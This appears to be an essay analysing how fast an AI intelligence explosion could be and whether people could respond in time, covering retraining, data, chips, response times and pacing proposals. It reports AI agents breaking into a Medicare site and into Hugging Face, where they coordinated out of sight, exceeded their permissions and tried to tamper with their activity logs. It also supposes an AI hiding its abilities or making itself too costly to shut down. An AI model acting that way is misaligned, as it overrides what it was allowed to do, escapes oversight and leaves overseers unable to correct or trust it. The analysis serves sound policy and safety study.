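To make the whole loop twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time. They can use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Progress then doubles in speed after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five. In the accelerating loop above, this would lengthen the time until the formula reaches infinity from 46 months to 55, an increase close to Davidson's estimate of 20%.

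Retraining causes a larger delay when acceleration is faster. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace of progress, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings. The calculation assumes that developers can always shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. If they can't, retraining could be a much greater obstacle.

A separate spreadsheet model gives longer delays. In it, AI systems suddenly take over all the research when training still takes 100 days and algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit software would meet in practice.

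| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The two methods give different delays because in the theoretical one, training runs get shorter as AI gradually takes over research, while in the spreadsheet, AI takes over before anyone has shortened them. Companies have already automated much of their research step by step, so the theoretical method's smaller delay now looks more realistic, provided they also shorten their training runs.

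Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months when AI takes over the research. Progress could be faster than his analysis suggests, because it leaves out gains from better tools, better instructions and more efficient ways to run an existing model, none of which needs a new training run. Progress could also be slower, because the analysis lets training times shrink without limit, whereas Ord's argument about a minimum generation time implies that acceleration eventually stops. Neither correction brings the delay close to a human generation. Retraining could turn months into a few years, but a three-month run would have to take about a hundred times as long to match the time a child takes to grow up.

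### Data

Language models learn from far more text than any person could read, and developers have already used most of the best text on the internet. Data could slow AI research if there is too little of it, if its quality is too low, or if it doesn't cover the skills that AI needs.

In its 2026 analysis, Forethought isn't worried about the amount of data. More efficient software reaches the same ability with less computing power and data, so a software explosion doesn't depend on ever larger datasets. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

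A lack of high-quality training material could also slow the loop. Developers now pay experts to record how they solve difficult problems, and they turn existing programs into exercises for AI. Both methods rely on skills that people already have. Once AI is better than any expert, it has to produce training material that is better than any that exists. It can do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and learning from the best answer, but the extra thinking takes computing power.

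New techniques could also make existing data less useful. AI systems understand today's methods of AI research because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use them. If an AI invents a completely different method, there will be one write-up and no tutorials. If the AI still needs many more examples than a person does, it might be worse at using its own invention than the old methods. It could write the missing examples itself, but training on AI-written material often works less well.

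Forethought thinks these problems would slow an explosion, probably by less than a factor of two. It thinks the explosion would still accelerate, because the problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. If every doubling of efficiency took 50% longer, the accelerating loop in the first table would need 4.3 years for ten doublings instead of 2.9, but each doubling would still be quicker than the last.

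This is the weakest part of the case. If good training material gets harder to make with every step above human level, the problem raises β rather than just lengthening each step by the same proportion. In the same loop, raising β from 0.4 to 0.7 would lower the returns to research from 1.5 to 0.86 and end the acceleration. Nobody has measured whether the difficulty would grow this way, because AI has only recently passed the best people in some fields. Forethought notes that progress may not have slowed in areas where data have already come close to expert quality, which would suggest that the effect is small.

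Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy organisation, also expects the need for data to slow an explosion. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI first needs data to learn how to research new kinds of model. Davidson, who also wrote Forethought's data analysis, answers that the "market economy will find a way". The article cites guesses that companies use about 20% of their computing power to produce data, so they already have strong reasons to make it cheaper.

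Data from outside the company would take longer to collect. An AI that is excellent at AI research may know little about running a warehouse or preparing a court case. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in each job could record about 300 years of work in four months. But companies may refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors, and employees may refuse to train their replacements. Collection could therefore be only as fast as these organisations allow. That delay would slow AI's spread through the economy more than its improvement at AI research, because an AI company already owns the records of its own research.

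### Hard-to-check work and easy gains

AI agents can quickly test whether a change makes a training program faster, but not whether a research programme will lead to a breakthrough in three years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to improve faster in "narrow" abilities, such as coding and optimisation, than in broad ones, such as research judgement.

If AI can improve only part of the work, progress may speed up only briefly. By Amdahl's law, if training a model has two equally costly stages and AI can improve only one, even a thousandfold saving in that stage cuts the total cost by almost half. People would still have to improve the other stage to cut it much further.

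Some parts of the work can also be improved only up to a known limit. For example, if the low-level programs that tell chips how to carry out a calculation already use 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, no AI can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues say many people have noticed that AI agents quickly reach diminishing returns when they optimise algorithms on their own.

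When the supply of good internet text began to limit progress, AI developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, and overall progress kept up. An AI that could only tune existing methods might not make such a change. In that case, people would still have to find the next approach. With help from many fast AI assistants, they would probably need years rather than decades, but it is hard to set an upper limit on the delay because a new idea could take any length of time to find.

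### Chips, factories and power

AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes loops in software, chip technology and chip production. In the two chip loops, AI designs better chips or helps to build more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop, as the earlier comparison of generation times showed, but they can supply the computing power it lacks.

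Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ask in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025) whether the software loop alone could produce explosive growth. Their 2026 paper, which Cunningham and colleagues use, gives a general rule for loops that feed each other. In this invented example of the rule, each number is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when one input is 1% higher.

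| | 1% more efficient software | 1% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on yearly software progress | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Effect on yearly additions to computing power | 0.3% | 0.8% |

If only one of these inputs grows, progress slows in percentage terms, because a 1% increase in that input raises its yearly growth by less than 1%. If both inputs are 1% higher, the yearly growth of each rises by 1.1%, so progress accelerates. The general test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of a larger table of this kind, a single number calculated from the table, is above 1.

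A software loop with returns below 1 could therefore still accelerate as part of a larger loop. In part of that larger loop, better AI earns a company more revenue, which it spends on more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors have paid for much of their computing.

The larger loop can go only as fast as its physical parts. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Power stations and chip factories take years to build. AI could shorten the planning, but concrete has to set, and each machine in a factory has to arrive and work. Cunningham and colleagues add that spending on computing power can't keep growing much faster than the economy forever.

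Hardware is the obstacle most likely to cause delays nearly as long as those of the human-paced routes. A new generation of chip-making machines could take as long to develop as a scientist takes to grow up. But not every improvement in AI requires a new generation, and engineers can keep building chips with existing machines in the meantime.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

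Most of them also named things that might hold it back. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One researcher at a leading company saw no obvious limit apart from data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of these thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

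Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Each group was credible in some ways but had reasons to be biased. Company staff had seen models improve firsthand and earlier objections fail, but they had also chosen to join companies whose investors like to hear about rapid progress. Academics had less to gain from optimism, but some said colleagues might think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion.

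The study is useful for the reasons participants gave, but its numbers don't measure what AI researchers in general believe. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The team found some invitees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts, so people who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to take part. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for some of the results. The interviews took place before most of the automation of 2026. Several participants described AI agents that could manage software tasks of one or two hours, and one suggested 10,000 lines of correct code as a sign of real progress.

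### What a human pace would require

The research model shows how low the returns would have to be to slow the loop to a human pace. If they are at the bottom of the estimated range, 0.4, with λ at 0.6 and β at 1.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, as before, then with the same chips throughout, each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last. The first six take 24 years in total and make the software 64 times as efficient. The seventh takes another 21 years, about as long as a child takes to become a scientist.

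The machine loop would then run at a human pace. Current estimates don't rule this out, but it requires the supply of chips to stop growing. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, efficiency growth would still settle at about 2.2-fold a year despite the same poor returns, because each year's new chips would run more AI researchers. If computing power grew by only 10% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by less than 7% a year and take about 11 years to double.

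Computing power can't grow 3.3-fold a year for long, since five more years at that rate would multiply today's stock by almost 400. The slowdown might therefore come, but only after several years of enormous improvement in both chips and software. Whether AI would still be near human level by then depends on how much those gains increase its ability. The model measures only efficiency, so it can't be used to estimate this.

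## Whether slower routes leave people time to respond

The argument's last premise is that human-paced routes leave people time to respond, while AI may not. Shortages of chips, data or good ideas could stretch a round of AI research from months to a few years, but that might still be too fast for people to manage. Testing the premise requires looking at how long real responses take.

### What a response takes

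A response has four stages. To notice a change, someone has to be looking in the right place and willing to tell others. To understand it, people need expertise and a way to check what has happened. To agree on what to do, those with the power to act have to want compatible things. To act, they need legal authority and a tool that works, such as an off switch, a software patch or a vaccine factory.

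All four stages went quickly for HAWK, a method of signing digital messages. It was a candidate for a US standard because it was expected to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then took about 60 hours to find an attack that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made the attack public on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). But Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had between four and eight weeks to respond.

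The designers also had an unusually easy job. Anthropic's code carried out the whole attack on a small version of HAWK, so the result was simple to check. Experts had nearly found the attack themselves. Daan van Gent, who had worked on the problem with Ludo Pulles, believes only one modest step was missing (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). Few people had to agree to withdraw HAWK, and withdrawing it broke nothing because no product used it. If banks had already relied on it, they would have had to replace it in all their systems.

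People took longer to understand a result from another part of the same project. Mythos Preview spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody could run the attack in full, because it needs an impossible amount of data. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't specialists in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

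The Australian government was much slower to learn that an AI agent had hacked into a statistics site run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
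|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

It took 88 days to confirm the flaw, and nobody in the government knew of the break-in for 83 of them. OpenAI found the break-in only by reviewing billions of agent runs, and took another four weeks to tell the agency. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. The harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS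 News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI was also slow to notice when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the attack. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to do security tests separately, set up a shared message board and got onto the internet without permission. The agents then obtained private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their activity. If agents succeed in doing this, even a careful search may find nothing.

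Agreement between countries can take far longer than any of this. On 21 November 2026 governments decided to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which can attack targets with little or no human oversight. They had been discussing them for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They plan to develop the rules within two years, and The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that they left open whether the rules will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes the countries with the technology as the reluctant ones. Much of the delay came from disagreement, since everyone involved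 already knew about the weapons.

Governments can agree faster when the danger is plain. In 1987, they signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This was 28 months after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, but 13 years after chemists first warned about those chemicals.

The table compares these responses with the earlier estimates of about six months for a round of AI research and 26 years for a quick round of iterated embryo selection.

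| Response | Time taken | Rounds of AI research | Rounds of embryo selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, from private warning to withdrawal | 4 to 8 weeks | 0.2 to 0.3 | Under 0.01 |
| Medicare, from break-in to confirmed flaw | 88 days | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Autonomous weapons, from first talks to planned rules | 15 years | 30 | 0.6 |

A company or government agency can therefore respond within one round on either route. If a treaty took 15 years, the first generation from iterated embryo selection would still be growing up by the time it was done, but AI research would have gone through about 30 rounds.

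### The case that slow routes are manageable

People can see most human-paced changes coming. When an advertising watchdog ruled against Nucleus in September 2026, the oldest child selected using the company's intelligence predictions was at most about six months old. An AI company, by contrast, can use a new model in its own research for months before outsiders know it exists.

Human-paced changes also arrive one person at a time. If clinics select 50,000 embryos a year, they add at most that many enhanced people, who then take two decades to grow up. Software can spread much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, the same chips could do the work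 of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even two million would far outnumber the few thousand researchers at the leading companies.

A government that dislikes the early results of enhancement can stop before the next round. If it bans embryo selection, the children already born can't improve the technique until they grow up. CeSIA's *1.6 Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, makes a similar point about AI. Developers now find ways users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, then fix those flaws in the next version. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every such flaw before releasing the model, because it could soon become too powerful to correct safely.

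Extra time also improves decisions. In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

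MacAskill and Moorhouse add that technological progress can speed up without people speeding up too. They compare this to living through the same century of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### How a slow change can get out of hand

Slow change doesn't help if people waste the time. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least four weeks before it told Australia, and governments talked about autonomous weapons for 13 years while armies kept developing them. When change is gradual, the need to act may never be obvious. If enhanced children make up 1% of births one year and 1.2% the next, a minister with more urgent problems can easily leave the matter to a successor.

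Because a human-paced route is slow, evidence of problems also arrives late. Suppose 50,000 enhanced children are born every year and a serious drawback appears only at age 21. By then there would be about a million enhanced people, nearly all too young to show whether they have it. A ban would prevent further enhanced births, but the people already born would keep the chosen variants and could pass them to their own children. An AI developer who discovers a fault in a model can at least stop using the model.

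Competition could make embryo selection hard to refuse. Parents who dislike it might still use it if they expected their child's classmates to have an advantage, and a couple whose own country banned it could travel to a clinic abroad. Governments would face similar pressure. A country that refused would lose little for the first 20 years. But if enhancement then proved important, the country would need at least another 20 years to raise its own enhanced scientists, whereas a country that changes its mind about AI can buy or copy a system within months. Slow routes therefore give governments longer to negotiate, but also make it harder to catch up after a mistake.

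The delay in the evidence damages the premise more than the wasted time does. Better politics could fix the wasted time, but the delay comes with the route itself, so regulators would have to keep the number of enhanced children small for about two decades before they knew enough to allow more.

### Whether society could control enhanced people

A society with time to respond could still fail to control the people it had enhanced. The forum post *The biological intelligence explosion* predicts that enhanced people would be easier to align than AI, meaning their goals would be more likely to fit with everyone else's, because they could at least understand human values. But people can understand values they don't share, as a skilled swindler understands what victims care about. Societies have courts, elections and police because people don't simply trust each other to share their goals.

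According to the post, enhanced people would be harder to control than AI in one respect. Programmers could try to build good goals into an AI from the start, but nobody has access to a person's "source code". Regulators could oversee the enhancement process, but the post calls such oversight a cruder tool than designing a mind from scratch.

This contrast is weaker for today's AI, because developers don't write goals into neural networks line by line. But they can still test a model as much as they like and delete it if it turns out badly. Nobody could do this to enhanced people without violating their rights, and those rights are a large part of why they would be hard to control. A government couldn't switch them off, read their thoughts or make them take part in experiments.

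Other traits would make enhanced people easier to control. They need sleep, live in one place and can't make copies of themselves in another country. They would also differ from one another, so some would probably help catch those who broke the law.

Biology also limits how far ahead people with enhanced intelligence could get. The post suggests that a modern diet could easily feed a brain that used ten times as much energy. A commenter replied that such a brain would need about twice the body's normal total blood flow, and the writer accepted that this might be a problem. The writer still expects that human intelligence could rise a long way. Ordinary institutions can probably control a scientist who is somewhat cleverer than any alive today, since they have dealt with geniuses before, but they have no experience of people who are as far beyond the best scientists as those scientists are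 beyond an average adult.

Enhanced people might also start building AI, and one commenter on the post expected this to happen after moderate enhancement at most. In that case, a government watching birth rates and clinics would be monitoring the wrong activity.

### Whether AI has to outrun the response

AI progress could speed up a great deal before many governments could finish writing a law. Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress might become after AI takes over all research on its own software. They start with efficiency doubling every four and a half months, and use estimates of past returns to research, which imply that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. An 88-day delay like Australia's would then allow as much progress as nearly two and a half years does now.

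The calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data, so the acceleration could be slower or might not happen. Seventeen months is also long enough for many responses, though not for repeating the weapons negotiations. A company can stop a training run in a day, and a government with the legal power to close a data centre could do so in a week.

The right comparison also depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up attack and defence at similar rates when both consist mainly of software. AI can both find security flaws and write patches for them, although slow human procedures can still delay defenders, as when an email about Medicare sat unread for a day and a half. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person.

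People might also get more warning of advanced AI than the calculation implies. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, and new technologies would still need experiments, supply chains and permits. This could leave time for some responses, with the greatest risk of delay in those that need many governments to agree or a lot of physical work.

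### Faster responders

AI could speed up the response too. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came from slow detection and reporting. If OpenAI had monitored the agent with software that raised an alarm at once, and told the agency the same day, Australia could have confirmed the flaw after about five days instead of 88. AI could also help people understand results, for example by checking a proof that takes two people a month to verify.

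Agreement is harder to speed up. AI advisers could draft treaties and suggest compromises, but they couldn't make Russia want rules it opposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such advisers might help significantly, though good decisions would still be limited by how fast people think and institutions act.

The same help also creates a new risk, because people would rely on AI to watch AI. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. The agents that tried to tamper with their records at Hugging Face show why one AI's report on another needs independent checks.

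### Proposals to watch and pace AI

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses before an intelligence explosion begins, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

They would start by making AI research easier for outsiders to see. Companies would report standard figures to governments and independent auditors, such as how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their spending between people and chips. Companies would also have to report incidents involving AI systems they use internally, which existing rules don't cover adequately. Independent evaluators might test a system before its developer used it for research, and some might work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear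 power plants.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to have ways to slow AI research down. Governments could limit how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period, or let companies continue only if they have adequate safety measures. Governments could also arrange with data centres in advance how to pause particular research jobs, and develop tools to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

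Reporting would be useful whether or not an explosion happened, and it would require much less agreement than a pause. It would also address the stage that took longest in the Medicare case. But a report helps only if someone has the authority to act on it.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If companies kept to such an agreement, people could decide between rounds of improvement whether to go on, which is one of the advantages of the slower routes.

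The proposal needs a way to measure ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's results on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its AI became more powerful.

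Limiting computing power would be easier to check, but Kaplan attributes most of Claude's recent progress to better algorithms, which such a limit wouldn't stop. A workable agreement would probably need several measures and regular updates. It would also need to include most of the leading companies, since one that refused to join could overtake the rest.

### Preparing in advance

Some responses are possible only if people prepare them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power once AI can do most human work. Countries have more reason to sign one while nobody knows who will be ahead, because a country with a clear lead has much less to gain from sharing.

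They also recommend making it easier for governments to use advanced AI, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group controls them all. Lawyers could start working out what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. Leaders who already understood the possible dangers would have less to learn in a crisis. Chan and colleagues add emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control over AI, along with war games to practise them.

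Preparation has limits, because nobody can write a detailed plan for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Plans also go out of date, and a government might spend years preparing for an intelligence explosion that never comes. But many of these measures would be useful anyway. For example, a government that can quickly check a report from a software company is also better protected against human hackers.

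### Response time and the time available

People can manage an improvement loop if, once a change first becomes detectable, they can respond before it becomes impractical to reverse. The loop's speed alone doesn't determine whether they can. The table gives four invented examples.

| Change | Time available | Response | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected children turn out at 15 to have a high risk of mental illness, and will start having children of their own at 28 | 13 years | 15 years to negotiate a treaty | No |
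| The same | 13 years | 3 years to pass a national law | Yes |
| An AI model shows signs of sabotage three months before its developer will use it to train a successor | 3 months | 1 day to stop using it | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks out and will have copied itself to computers around the world within a day | 1 day | 88 days to find and confirm the break-in | No |

Slower routes usually leave people more time to respond, but not if the warning signs appear late or the response is even slower. AI can be manageable even though each round of improvement is short, if its developers watch it closely and can stop it without anyone else's permission.

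People may find it hard to recognise when reversal becomes impractical. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant imagined an AI that trades shares and arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful financial firms. Such an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent or hide anything. The firms could watch it grow and still decide every day that they couldn't afford to switch it off.

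## What the comparison implies for the speed of takeoff

Even if AI improves faster than human biology, takeoff could still be slow. Suppose a human generation takes 25 years and AI completes each round of improvement in a tenth of that time, or two and a half years. If AI needed ten rounds to get from human level to far beyond it, takeoff would last 25 years, and a parliament could pass several laws between rounds.

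The ratio between the speeds of the two routes also depends on the slower one. A round of AI research takes about six months, so it is about 50 times as fast as a 25-year human generation. If scientists learned to edit the genes of working adults and cut the human round to eight years, AI would be only about 16 times as fast, but its takeoff would last just as long.

The length of a takeoff depends on how long each round takes and how many rounds AI needs.

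| Length of a round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years | 75 years |
| 6 months | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 1 month |

Nobody knows how many rounds of self-improvement AI would need for a takeoff, partly because intelligence has no agreed scale. But if each round takes six months, a takeoff can't happen in days.

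### A tenfold speed-up without an explosion

Even without an intelligence explosion, progress can be too fast to manage. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. Progress would follow the same curve as with human researchers alone, but each year would bring a decade of it, so a government elected for four years would have to deal with 40 years of progress.

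The tenfold speed-up could come from shorter rounds or from larger gains per round. If each round shrank from six months to 18 days, people would see a rapid series of small changes. If rounds still took six months, each new model would bring five years of progress at the old pace. Ord worries that such large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. The speed-up would also widen the gaps between companies. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, making the leader more likely to win outright.

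If AI speeds up progress by a constant factor, the takeoff lasts as long as people alone would need, divided by that factor. If people would need 30 years to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, a tenfold speed-up would shorten that to three years and a twofold speed-up to 15.

The tenfold pace might not last. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year at the old pace, a year at the tenfold pace would make them about 60 million times as efficient, and software could reach its limits before then. But even six months at the tenfold pace would bring five years of progress.

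### What a takeoff of days, months or years would need

AI's advantage over biology is only one premise in an argument for a takeoff of any particular length. The table gives the others.

| Length of takeoff | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Days | AI can make huge gains without training a new model, running long experiments or adding chips, and nobody has to approve the changes |
| Months | AI does nearly all the research, and either a few rounds are enough or each round takes weeks |
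| Years | AI does most of the research, and its gains don't fade before it is far beyond human ability |

A takeoff lasting years has the weakest requirements. It could happen even if returns to research were somewhat below 1, as long as companies kept adding chips. For a takeoff lasting months, people must stop being the slowest part of research. By Amdahl's law, if people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast.

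A takeoff that took only days would have to come from quick changes, such as rewriting the software around a model, and Ord expects the gains from these to run out soon. An AI might suddenly get more computing power by breaking into other companies' data centres, but it would still need a way to turn that power into greater ability within days.

Research on genes or implants can't show whether any of these conditions hold. For example, proving that embryo selection will always be slow would provide no information about how long an AI takeoff would last.

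### Abrupt or continuous

The best-known dispute about takeoff speed is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard way of training AI models on human feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate, which took place mostly in late 2021.

Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, it doubled about every 25 years. He reasoned that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. So AI that is mediocre at improving itself should already be speeding up research before any AI is great at it.

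Even what people call a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. If output grew smoothly, successive doublings might take eight, four, two and one years, for a total of 15 years. A government that waited until the four-year doubling ended before acting would have only three years until the end of the one-year doubling.

Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a feedback loop can have an enormous effect. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. AI that is mediocre at improving itself might therefore come only days before AI that is great at it. He also noted that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

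Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could have made them much better at both. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so they would probably find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the company finally opens one, its sales leap, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. On this view, human evolution is weak evidence for a sudden leap in AI.

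Yudkowsky also thinks steady progress could look sudden. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market, limiting its effect on economic output, and an AI might hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 might lead to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

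Events since then support Christiano's view that there would be an intermediate stage, since AI has been doing a growing share of AI research for more than a year without doing all of it. But events also support Yudkowsky's doubts about using economic output as a warning. Output must grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and the world economy is growing much more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would come before any four-year doubling of output.

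The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because both expected steady progress until shortly before the end. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving slightly higher odds of an early win. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, but this is weak evidence about how a takeoff would go.

### The slower view from economics

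Hanson expected AI to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, with many inventions spreading over decades and helping to produce the next ones. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, make a similar argument in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The Industrial Revolution came from mechanical power together with changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people to cities. Very capable AI would likewise be one of many changes needed to transform the economy.

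The argument is convincing about economic growth, because a brilliant AI can't produce much without factories, power stations and customers, but it is less convincing about AI research, which a few companies can do without waiting for the rest of the economy. AI could therefore become far more capable than people while output grew slowly. It might be dangerous before it made anyone much richer, since breaking into computers takes less equipment than making cars.

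Even the slower view allows for enormous speed eventually, since Hanson thought an economy run by brain emulations could double within three months.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought the two sides together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He asked Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at over 50%, though Erdil said 10 to 20% in the conversation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

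Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Erdil describes this as perhaps ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of chips, and doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in it. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027. He expects its weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear soon afterwards.

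Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the old pace, only twice as fast as Ord's constant tenfold speed-up. Erdil's forecast leaves an 80% chance of no explosion by 2029, but the chance of a manageable pace could be lower, because progress could be too fast to manage without counting as an explosion.

Erdil's timelines have also become much shorter. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he once expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil now expects full automation in 14 years. Full automation and rapid growth are different milestones, so the comparison only roughly measures how much his view has changed.

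Two weeks before the debate, Patel announced that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He relies partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and partly on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

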